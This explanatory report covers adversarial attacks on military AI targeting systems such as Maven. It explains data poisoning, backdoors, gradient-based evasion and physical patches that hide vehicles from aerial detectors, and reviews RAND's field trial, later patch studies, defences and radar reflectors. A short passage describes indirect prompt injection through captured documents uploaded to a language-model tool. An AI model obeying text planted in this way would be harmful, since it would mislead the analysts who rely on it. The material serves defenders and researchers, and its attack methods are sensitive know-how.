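# Adversarial manipulation of military AI: the weaknesses commanders and personnel need to understand

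## How military machine-learning systems work and where an enemy can interfere

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a program that recognises tanks, engineers supply many labelled pictures of tanks instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Armed forces now use this kind of software to search drone and satellite imagery, sort radar returns and intercepted signals, steer vehicles and draft intelligence reports. Its behaviour depends on the data used to build it and the data it receives in use, and an enemy can often influence both.

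An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system give wrong, useless or revealing output. Most of the vocabulary in this field follows a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not cover ordinary break-ins to computers and networks, which older cybersecurity taxonomies classify. The distinction matters in practice because an enemy who repaints a vehicle never touches the defender's network and so sets off no intrusion alarm.

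### Systems in service in 2026

The main American example is the Maven Smart System. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers and analyses data and makes recommendations to a human who decides. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision. In *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer recalled that analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days watching those feeds (Stanley, 2026).

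Palantir, an American data company, builds the current Maven platform. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models pick out possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts review and validate these labels. A user can then select a detection, compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all in one interface. Maven also includes language-model tools, one of which works on documents that users upload. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core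 Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by 22 September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In the same article, Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, by Stanley's count, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems in the American forces. Having one system is convenient, but it also means that one wrong detection can reach many users at once.

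Other armies have similar systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments at both tactical and strategic level. It also gives the best-known figure for what Maven can do: a targeting cell of 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did work that took 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. That figure measures speed and staffing, but not how often the system makes errors, either in normal use or under attack. General-purpose chatbots have spread even further. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's official platform for them, has 1.2 million users, according to Stanley's testimony.

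### From a photograph to a box on the screen

The easiest way to find where an enemy can interfere is to follow one system through its life. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, three researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, did this for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imaginary program that recognises enemy armoured vehicles. This section uses the same example.

**Collection and labelling.** The developers gather thousands of daylight and infrared images of the vehicles, taken from different angles and in varied light. Analysts draw a box around each vehicle and give it a class, such as "tank" or "truck". The images and labels form the training data. Nobody can verify every picture in so large a set, which leaves it vulnerable to a poisoning attack, where an attacker corrupts the data so that the model learns something the attacker wants.

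In the Modern War Institute example, an enemy who expects surveillance paints a red star on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, and the program learns to associate armour with red stars. When war begins, the enemy removes the stars from its tanks and paints them on civilian vehicles. Every label in the training data was correct. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. The red star is a thought experiment and probably too simple, since a program trained on plenty of older pictures of unmarked tanks could still use the shape of the hull and turret. But it shows that an attacker may be able to influence what a program learns without breaking into any system.

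**Training.** The model is a mathematical function, and training sets its many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Few developers start from scratch; many take a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own images. An attacker at the supplier could alter the parameters or the training code, which could create a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Routine accuracy tests tend to reveal crude poisoning that degrades the whole model, but a backdoor can leave accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, so an acceptance test that never includes the trigger will not find it.

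Once deployed, the finished model receives new images. Classification assigns a whole image to one class, while object detection, which a targeting system needs, classifies and locates each object in the image. The model gives each finding a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software displays only findings above some threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (reported targets that are not there), and raising it produces more false negatives (real targets that the system misses).

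An evasion attack alters the trained model's input so that it errs, without changing the model itself. To hide a tank, the attacker only has to push its score below the detection threshold, not make the model mistake it for a bus. Deployment also exposes the model to theft. An attacker can obtain its parameters, perhaps from a captured drone, or copy its behaviour by repeatedly giving it inputs and observing its outputs. On a battlefield, the enemy might do this by sending out different types of vehicle and watching which ones draw a response.

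**The operator's screen.** The operator sees a box, a label and perhaps a score. An analyst can reject a wrong box, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, may prevent this. If the software also contains a language model, the enemy can attack it through prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model processes for its user. This could happen in Maven's document tool, because an analyst who uploads a captured document puts the enemy's words into the model's input.

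### Why a small change can alter the output

Evasion often takes only a small change to the image, which makes it more than a minor nuisance. Small changes can work because of how the model is trained.

The loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output of a model with parameters θ fits the correct label y for an input x (the brightness of every pixel). The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct class a confidence near 1, and large when that confidence is near 0. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which describes how the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each one. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

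An attacker can use the same machinery the other way round. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. For each pixel this gives the direction of change, brighter or darker, that would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Vassilev and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

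Here ε is the size of the change to each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction, plus or minus.

A toy classifier makes this concrete. It takes four pixels with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 0.3. This gives a score z. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a confidence that the image shows a tank, and above 0.5 the classifier reports one. The loss for a real tank is minus the natural logarithm of that confidence. Its gradient at each pixel works out as −(1 − confidence) × weight. With ε = 0.15 the attack runs as follows:

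| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Gradient of the loss | Altered brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.54 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | +0.27 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | −0.81 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.50 | +0.54 | 0.65 |

The original image scores 1.0, which gives a confidence of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. The altered image scores −0.2, which gives a confidence of 0.45 and a loss of 0.80, so the classifier no longer reports a tank.

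A person would notice a change of 0.15, but real images have far more than four pixels, so an attacker can change each one by much less. Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 pixels, every weight has a size of 0.05, and an image of a tank scores 3, which is a confidence of 95 percent. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, to −2, and the confidence falls to 12 percent. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.05, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. A model can therefore work well despite dust and sensor noise and still fail when an attacker computes a change of the same size.

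Many deep neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough over small input changes for a single-step attack to work. In the best-known demonstration, which the Modern War Institute article retells, researchers added faint colours to a picture of a panda. The picture looked the same to a human, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers have not settled why networks are so sensitive. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues mention is that models rely on image features that do not match human perception.

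Changing individual pixels requires access to the digital image somewhere between the camera and the model, but an enemy in the field usually controls only the scene. Anything the enemy paints or prints, including the computed patterns known as adversarial patches, has to keep working as distance, angle, light and camera change. Researchers have done this with stickers on road signs and with printed spectacle frames, but at much closer range than most aerial surveillance.

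Defenders can add correctly labelled altered images to the training data. This method, called adversarial training, is among the better defences, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Nobody can offer the kind of security proof that supports modern cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers publish defences and others then break them; one team bypassed 13 defences. A supplier who calls a model "robust" should be able to say which attacks it withstood and whether the attackers knew about the defence.

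### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

The NIST taxonomy groups attackers' goals for recognition systems under availability, integrity and privacy. An enemy attacks availability by filling the display with so many false boxes that analysts stop using it. Hiding a column of tanks, or making the system identify an ambulance as a launcher, violates integrity. Privacy covers theft of the model as well as leaks about its training data. The Modern War Institute article describes how an enemy might discover, by probing a captured recogniser, that its developers had pictures of a secret weapon.

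An attacker may have access to the training data, the model, the source code, the inputs during operation, or only the answers to queries. The one form of access an enemy nearly always has is control over how its own forces look. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, writes that armed forces most want to send AI into areas the enemy holds or contests, because those are the most dangerous for soldiers. The enemy also has the most control over the surroundings there.

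Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. At one extreme, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. At the other, a black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Researchers use white-box attacks to test the worst case, so a high success rate in such a test does not carry over to an enemy who has never seen the model. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, acknowledges that most demonstrations took place in laboratory conditions, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, and that it was still unclear how well the attacks would work in real operations.

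Black-box methods have become efficient, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to a public online service, but such methods are close to useless against a targeting system if every query means driving a vehicle under a drone and waiting to see what happens.

An attacker who lacks access to the target model's internals can train a substitute model, compute a white-box attack on it and then use the result on the target. When an attack built on one model succeeds against another, this is called transfer. It can work because models trained for the same task often draw similar boundaries between classes. An enemy has plenty of photographs of its own tanks with which to train a substitute. The attack may still fail, and its success depends on the target's weaknesses as well as on the substitute.

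Not every attacker uses gradients. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. A military enemy may likewise find that paint and netting are enough to fool a model.

### Three causes of error that look alike

If a drone passes over a tank in a tree line and its detection model fails to mark the tank, the operator's screen looks the same whatever the cause. The enemy crew may have fixed a pattern to the turret that was computed to fool the model. The conditions may differ from the training data, for example because developers trained the model on desert images and the ground is now covered in snow. Or this may be one of the tanks that the model misses even in normal conditions.

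Ordinary mistakes, unfamiliar conditions and enemy action produce different patterns of error. Ordinary mistakes occur at a rate that testers can measure, and they are often scattered. A model that misses one tank in twenty will, on average, miss one in a column of twenty. Unfamiliar conditions produce errors in clusters, because a change such as the first snowfall affects every vehicle in the area. The Pentagon plans to address this problem, and Stanley told Congress that regional computing centres would adjust models to local data, such as data on the equipment found in the Indo-Pacific. An enemy can also make the model miss all twenty tanks, and can choose when to do it. An accuracy figure from ordinary testing covers only the scattered mistakes.

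Attacks and failures caused by unfamiliar conditions can overlap. An enemy who learns that a model's training images show tanks in desert camouflage can create unfamiliar conditions deliberately by repainting its tanks for woodland. NIST's taxonomy leaves out plain inaccuracy, which is reasonable for a document about attacks, but operators have to deal with both.

A high confidence score does not rule out any of these causes. The classifier calculates the score and the label together, so an attacker who changes one changes the other. In the 10,000-pixel example, doubling the change from 0.01 to 0.02 takes the tank's score from 3 to −7, which makes the classifier 99.9 percent confident that there is no tank. Unfamiliar objects cause a similar problem without any attacker. Many classifiers divide their confidence among the classes in their training data, with no class for anything else. Alhajjar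 cites cases in which classifiers found objects in random noise.

Some high-scoring detections are wrong even without enemy interference. Engineers call a model calibrated when its scores match its success rate, so that about 95 percent of detections with a score of 0.95 are correct. A thousand such detections will still include about fifty errors. A model calibrated on test images may not be calibrated on different kinds of images, or on images that an enemy has arranged. The operator sees no score at all for the tank in the tree line, because the system does not show detections that score below the display threshold.

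## Patterned patches against an aerial vehicle detector: RAND's field trial

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, used a Jeep and a drone in an outdoor test of how well printed patches hide a vehicle from detection software. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined which attacks an enemy could carry out in practice against the Pentagon's AI, what the enemy would need to know beforehand, and how well the attacks would work. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

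In the near-future scenario, the defender is searching for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. Analysts can review only a small part of this material, so software searches all of it, combines the findings from the different sensors and passes possible detections to a person for checking. The attacker wants the software to miss the asset. False negatives are especially harmful because people check only what the software reports and don't look again at places where it found nothing.

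RAND considered only attacks on the scene itself. It excluded attacks that alter the video after it leaves the camera, which would require first breaking into the defender's network. It also excluded decoys, partly for lack of time and money and partly because its sponsor, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, preferred to leave them out. The camera tests, which ran alongside separate work on radar and voice recordings, were therefore limited to what an attacker could paint, print or place near the asset.

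### The Jeep under the drone

The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with some buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. A professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of 0 to 400 ft. In some runs the Jeep carried one or more printed patches, and the team also laid patches on the ground along its route. Other runs had no patches, for comparison.

RAND then ran three detectors on the footage. All had the same standard design, Faster R-CNN, but RAND trained each on a different collection of overhead images. Two of the collections, xView and Cars Overhead with Context, show towns and suburbs from far above. The third was RAND's own drone footage of a Humvee in the desert. Vehicles appear at a different size in each collection, so together the detectors roughly covered the drone's range of altitudes.

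The trial's conditions favoured the attacker. The team computed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, using a published method that had already worked on real objects. They used only colours that a printer can produce, and they designed one patch to work at different sizes. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors.

The outdoor results were much weaker. Even without patches, the detectors had some trouble with the Jeep, since none of them had a class for it and two had never been trained on desert scenes. The xView model often labelled it a building, but all three still drew a box around it in most frames. With the patches in place, the detectors drew the boxes incorrectly, but only up to about 100 ft, because above that the drone's camera could not resolve the pattern. In sample frames from 100 ft, two of the detectors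 marked the Jeep as two separate objects.

Under the usual scoring rules, two boxes in place of one is an error, but it hides a vehicle poorly because an analyst who checked either box would be looking at the right spot. Zhang and colleagues give sample frames and the approximate height limit for the outdoor runs, but no detection rate for each height. Their trial therefore does not show how often a patch kept the detector from marking the Jeep at all.

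The digital and outdoor tests also differed in setting. RAND ran the digital test on the same image collections used to train the detectors, and the outdoor test in a place that was new to both the detectors and the patches. The new scenery, rather than printing and distance, may account for some of the lost effect.

### Scale, angle and light

Distance weakens a patch because a camera records a limited number of pixels. Suppose an attacker prints a pattern of 200 by 160 coloured cells on a sheet of A0 paper (1,189 by 841 mm) and covers most of a car's roof with it. If each pixel of the drone's image covers 5 cm of ground, the sheet takes up about 24 by 17 pixels, and a coarse version of the pattern remains. If each pixel covers 30 cm, which is typical of high-resolution satellite images, the sheet takes up only about 4 by 3 pixels. Each of those pixels averages more than two thousand cells,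 which blurs out the pattern. The car is still about 15 pixels long, and a detector trained on such images may well find it.

The angle of view adds to the problem. RAND compares its drone, up to 400 ft high and about 0.4 km from the Jeep, with a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 ft and 250 km away. The aircraft's line of sight meets the ground at less than two degrees, so a sheet lying flat on a roof would appear to have at most 3 percent of its true depth. The 841 mm side of the A0 sheet would look less than 3 cm deep. The attacker cannot choose where the aircraft flies or tilt the roof towards it.

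Light matters because it changes the colours of a printed patch, whereas a digital patch has fixed colours. Shade darkens the pattern, low sun tints it, and the printer and camera each shift the colours a little more. RAND named lighting among the difficulties of overhead imagery but did not measure its effect separately.

From these results, RAND estimated that an attacker would need patterns at least the size of a football field, which would suit only targets that seldom move. This is an extrapolation, and it depends on the camera as much as on the distance. A longer lens puts more pixels on both the vehicle and the patch. The 100 ft limit is also specific to RAND's camera and patches. A patch may work when the image is sharp enough to show its pattern, and small drones that fly low often capture such images.

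Zhang and colleagues recommend that the defender use this sensitivity to scale. Software can enlarge or shrink each image, run separate detectors on the different versions and combine the results, since a patch that works at one size will probably fail at another. The idea is sensible, but they report no test of it.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND also has an argument against patches that would hold at any altitude. Suppose the attacker did produce an excellent patch, and the detector missed the vehicle in 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the 1 percent that remain give

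30 × 0.01 = 0.3 detections a second, or one every 3.3 seconds.

RAND considers this enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to track the vehicle. On the same figures, a vehicle in view for ten seconds has a 5 percent chance of escaping detection (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times), and one in view for a full minute has a chance of about one in 70 million. If this argument holds, a patch would have to be almost perfect to be of any use against video.

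An endnote gives the condition that the errors must be uncorrelated, meaning that a miss in one frame must not make a miss in the next any more or less likely. In video, however, a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because little changes in the thirtieth of a second between them. A vehicle at 36 km/h moves only 33 cm in that time, and the patch, the paint, the sunlight and the drone's height hardly change.

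The average time between detections depends on how long each result lasts. In a simple model, the detector's success or failure lasts for a time T before conditions change enough to produce a fresh result, and 1 percent of fresh results are detections. The average time from the start of one detection to the start of the next is then T divided by 0.01. If T is a thirtieth of a second, this gives RAND's 3.3 seconds. If T is one second, it gives 100 seconds, and if T is ten seconds, nearly 17 minutes. The attack succeeds in 99 percent of frames in all three cases. With the longer values of T, a vehicle could often drive from one hiding place to another without being detected, although any detection would last long enough for someone to notice.

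RAND's trial suggests that a detector's misses tend to occur in consecutive frames. The patches worked when the drone was low and failed when it was high, and a drone's altitude changes over many frames. A street-level test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) also supports this. Researchers filmed a pedestrian at 30 frames a second, using a phone in a car that approached from 20 m away at about 7 km/h. The detector scored the person above 0.9 when they held blank paper and failed completely when they held the patch. The researchers ranked competing patches by how long each kept the person undetected, which makes sense only if misses tend to follow one another. The range was far shorter than in aerial surveillance, so the durations would not carry over.

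Another weakness of the calculation is that it treats a single-frame detection as enough to display a vehicle. Software that worked this way would also show every momentary false alarm, so designers often require several detections close together. If a system required detections in three of five consecutive frames, then with independent errors and a 99 percent miss rate it would display the vehicle roughly once in an hour and a half. More sophisticated software could try to link single detections 3.3 seconds apart. A vehicle at 36 km/h travels 33 m in that time, so linking its detections is easy on an empty desert track and much harder in traffic.

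Defenders can reduce correlated misses by viewing the target from different positions. A drone that circles its target keeps changing the angle and scale, and a second drone elsewhere provides a more independent view. Watching for longer from the same position helps much less than RAND's figure of 3.3 seconds implies, because that figure is best read as the result when every frame counts as a new look.

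### Better results for a patch on the roof

Later research on the same problem has reported better results for the roof patch than RAND did. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, examined attacks on YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018. They adapted it to overhead views using Cars Overhead with Context, one of the datasets RAND had used. Like RAND, they assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. They compared a patch on the car's roof with three strips laid on the ground around the car, and with a reduced version that had strips on only two sides.

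The attack is designed to lower the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. A computer adjusts the pattern step by step to reduce this score, with penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring cells. The second penalty smooths the pattern, and moderate smoothing worked best in tests with the strips. Patterns made without this penalty cut the scores by 33 percent, moderately smoothed patterns by about 80 percent, and the smoothest patterns by only 47 percent, because heavy smoothing removes the detail that disturbs the detector.

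Woo and Lee use one measure for digital tests and another for physical ones. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) compares each detection before and after the patch. If s is the original score and ŝ the score with the patch, it is the average of

(s − ŝ) / s

over all detections, so a higher value means a stronger attack. Outdoors nobody can film exactly the same frame with and without a patch. The objectness score ratio (OSR) therefore divides the average score in the patched footage by the average score in the unpatched footage:

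OSR = mean of ŝ / mean of s

A lower OSR means a stronger attack. If two cars score 0.9 and 0.8 without patches and 0.09 and 0.4 with them, the scores fall by 90 and 50 percent, so the AORR is 70 percent. The OSR is the mean score with patches, 0.245, divided by the mean score without them, 0.85, or about 0.29.

In the digital tests the strips around the car worked best, with an AORR of 85.51 percent against 72.59 percent for the roof patch. The strips lie on the ground, so their success shows how much this detector relies on a vehicle's surroundings. Woo and Lee also report mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or places its boxes badly. It was 56 without patches and 6 with the computed roof patch. A control patch with a random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20, which is nearly three quarters of the drop the computed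 patch caused. This result gives some support to RAND's earlier argument that cheaper methods often work as well as computed ones.

In the physical tests the order was reversed, and the roof patch worked better than the strips. On a side street the roof patch had OSRs between 0.197 and 0.343, while the strips had 0.429 for one car and 0.748 for another. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch does better because it moves with the car and stays aligned, whereas a small error in placing the strips spoils their effect.

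Woo and Lee's 2026 paper cites an earlier trial in its table of physical results and reports the same scores and frame counts. In that trial, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) filmed three cars with patches on coated paper, from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone over a car park. The two papers therefore report one physical trial, about as old as RAND's, and the 2026 paper does not independently confirm it.

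| | RAND's Jeep trial | Du and colleagues' car trial |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 0 to 400 ft | 40 m (131 ft) and 60 m (197 ft) |
| Patch size | Small enough for a Jeep; football-field size estimated for real surveillance distances | A0 sheet on the roof, or three strips of 3.2 by 0.2 m around the car |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full knowledge of the detectors | Full knowledge of the detector, and hundreds of images of the same place |
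| Detectors | Three, all Faster R-CNN | One, YOLOv3 |
| Outcome for patches on the vehicle | Effect gone above about 100 ft | OSR of 0.197 to 0.343 at 40 m, and 0.208 to 0.746 at 60 m |

Both of Du's camera positions were higher than 100 ft, so RAND's limit does not apply generally. The roof patch also lost little of its effect outside digital tests. On the street, it cut the average score by roughly 66 to 80 percent (an OSR of 0.197 to 0.343), compared with 71 percent in Du and colleagues' digital tests on the same street. The cars were moving in two of the street tests, although RAND had judged it infeasible for a mobile vehicle to carry patches on its roof.

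The attacker's preparation probably explains part of this difference. Du and colleagues computed the street patch from 780 photographs of that street, taken from the same building, and the car-park patch from 500 drone images of that car park. An enemy would have to know where and from what height the defender's drone would look, and photograph its own vehicles there beforehand. This is possible around a permanent base but unlikely for a column on the move.

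The range of 0.197 to 0.343 also leaves out the weaker results from the car park, where the OSR was 0.208 for a blue car in shade but 0.509 for a grey car in sunlight and 0.746 for a white one. Unpatched cars in the car park typically scored above 0.9, so a patched car with a ratio of 0.746 would still average about 0.67. That is well above the usual threshold of 0.5, and the operator would see the car's box in most frames. On the street, sunlight and shade made almost no difference to the grey car (0.251 and 0.255) and a moderate difference to the white car (0.285 and 0.197). Du and colleagues added rain, fog and snow by software instead of testing in them, and they did not test how the paper patches held up to mud.

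The large differences between cars also count against RAND's assumption about neighbouring frames. A car keeps its colour for the whole video, so if a patch works well on a blue car in shade and badly on a white car in sunlight, the misses will be concentrated on the blue car.

### Training a detector to resist patches

Defenders can retrain their detectors to cope with patches. In August 2026, a team led from the Georgia Institute of Technology published a method designed for cases where very few labelled images of the location are available, as is usual for armies and other users. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested it on Du's street images, using 780 for training and 63 for testing.

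Ordinary adversarial training computes new attacks throughout training, which tends to be unstable with so little data. ARMOR uses random patterns instead. The first stage is normal training on the local images. In the second, the software blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a randomly coloured patch on every car, so that the detector has to learn from the parts of the car that remain visible. The detector then begins to treat any area that is not black as a car, which produces many false positives. The third stage adds the complete images back in, which eliminates most of these false positives.

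The team then tested the detectors against patches on real car roofs. They used palm-sized toy cars to test motion blur, because driving real cars fast in a small space would have been dangerous. The scores below are averages, and 0.5 is the usual threshold for displaying a detection.

| Test | No local training | Ordinary local training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
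| Street, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

On the street, the defence lowered the score on clean images by 0.04 and kept the average score for patched cars well above the threshold. The drop was much larger with motion blur, where the score for cars without patches fell from 0.95 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR makes the detector rely so heavily on the car's appearance that it performs worse when blur changes that appearance. An army that installed such a defence would accept worse performance against fast vehicles in every mission to resist an attack that might never come.

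The printed patches came from an attacker who had the public version of the detector and the same training images but did not know about the defence. The team also tested patches computed with knowledge of the defence, but only digitally. The average score against these was 0.62, and the most effective variant of the attack lowered it to 0.48, just under the threshold. The other defences scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against attackers who knew about them, so ARMOR is a clear improvement, though an informed attacker could still hide some cars.

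Ordinary training on local images also helped. It raised the score under the printed patch from 0.01 to 0.38, and the digital tests suggest that a lower display threshold could have recovered more of the cars. In those tests, a patch built for the original detector cut the locally trained detector's average score to 0.36, yet average precision stayed at 0.99 out of 1. The detector scored the cars lower but still ranked them above almost everything else in the picture. On that street, a lower threshold would have recovered most of them with few false alarms, though it might not work so well in a landscape full of objects that resemble vehicles.

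### How far RAND's conclusion holds

RAND's scepticism is justified for high-altitude surveillance. A pattern small enough to fit on a vehicle blurs at long range and looks flattened from a shallow angle, and the attacker seldom knows the exact detector. In the ARMOR tests, a patch computed for YOLOv3 reduced the score of a newer and much smaller model only from 0.66 to 0.55 after ordinary local training. Published results may also overstate how well such attacks work. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some of the attacks they tried and suspected that the original papers had shown only their best examples.

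By contrast, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report that patterns placed around targets worked in real scenes and transferred well between aerial detectors. If this holds more widely, an attacker would need less knowledge than RAND supposed, and the weak results for strips on the street would be less typical.

Researchers have also worked on the problem of viewing angle by covering the whole target. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes a pattern for an entire car, tested in a driving simulator from all sides and from eye level up to 60 degrees. Its real-world tests used model cars at 1:24 scale. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing for soldiers on foot that is meant to work as a drone changes its height and angle, and reports lower detection rates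 across eight detectors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) limits its patterns to a small set of colours, closer to normal military camouflage, but expressly does not claim that they hide anyone outdoors. These papers make the attack look more practical than it did in 2021, but none includes a trial on full-sized military vehicles at the distances RAND had in mind.

The conclusion is weakest for small drones at low altitude. In Du's tests, cars lost most of their score at 40 m, and two of them were moving. A detector that guides a drone's final approach works at even shorter distances. A patch that fails at 400 ft may therefore begin to work as the drone descends, when the operator has the least time to question a lost target.

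RAND expected defenders to recover quickly once they had noticed an attack, because retraining a model against a known pattern is often easy and a software update can reach the force within hours. Noticing the attack is harder. RAND estimates that the time this takes is "highly variable", since it depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often somebody checks the footage by eye. In RAND's scenario, where people review only positive detections, a successful patch could keep working until someone looked at the raw video.

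RAND also concludes in its summary that adversarial attacks in general pose less risk than the literature implies, but its experiments on hiding objects do not support so broad a claim. RAND excluded two other cases. The first is an intruder in the defender's network, who would not have to worry about distance, angle or light. The digital test, in which detection fell to nearly zero, is the relevant one for such an intruder. RAND reasoned that anyone with this access could do more destructive things, but it also observed that subtle changes to the data would let the intruder stay inside unnoticed. The second is the use of decoys, which avoids most of the difficulties of hiding because the attacker wants the detector to find something. RAND noted that enough decoys could overwhelm the analysts who check each detection, until the defender had to ignore the system.

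## Fooling radar and signals systems, and what combining sensors protects

A printed patch works by changing colours, and only a camera records colour. The defender in RAND's scenario also had imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic. RAND tested attacks on these separately, then considered how much a defender gains by combining all three.

### How a moving radar forms an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures from radio echoes. An aircraft or satellite sends pulses to one side as it flies and records what the ground reflects. The radar supplies its own illumination, so it works at night, and its signals pass through cloud and smoke.

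The time an echo takes to return gives the distance to whatever reflected it. If the pulse covers a range of frequencies of width B (its bandwidth), the radar can separate two objects whose distances differ by at least about c / 2B, where c is the speed of light. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulate a radar with a bandwidth of 591 MHz, which gives a minimum difference of about 25 cm.

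Position along the flight path is harder to measure because the beam spreads. At the simulated radar's wavelength of 3.1 cm, the beam from an antenna one metre long is about 140 m wide at a distance of 4.5 km. A computer gets round this by combining echoes from many points on the flight path as though one very long antenna had received them all. That imaginary antenna is the "synthetic aperture". To separate points a distance d apart at range R, with wavelength λ, the aircraft has to fly roughly

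L = λR / 2d

To distinguish points 30 cm apart from 4.5 km away, the simulated aircraft must fly about 230 m while its radar collects data. It flies at 50 m a second and sends 1,200 pulses a second, so one image takes nearly five seconds and more than 5,000 pulses.

The brightness of each pixel in a radar image shows how much energy that spot sent back to the radar, which depends on shape, material and orientation. Metal vehicles usually look bright because they have many flat plates that meet at right angles. Ordinary ink or paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick, far thinner than the radar's wavelength, and its colour makes almost no difference to the echo. A painted or printed pattern that confuses a camera therefore does not appear in the radar image. Radar-absorbing paint would change the echo, but RAND considered it too expensive for use on the ground.

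### RAND's corner-reflector test

To alter a radar image, an attacker has to alter the echoes. One cheap tool for this is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. The plates bounce radar pulses arriving from a wide range of angles back the way they came. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar) of 500 square metres, enough to obscure objects near it.

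RAND ran its test entirely on a computer. The vehicle images came from MSTAR, a public collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of vehicle. RAND used a version that places them in larger radar scenes, and trained a detector to locate each vehicle and name its type. The team then simulated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the centre of the vehicles.

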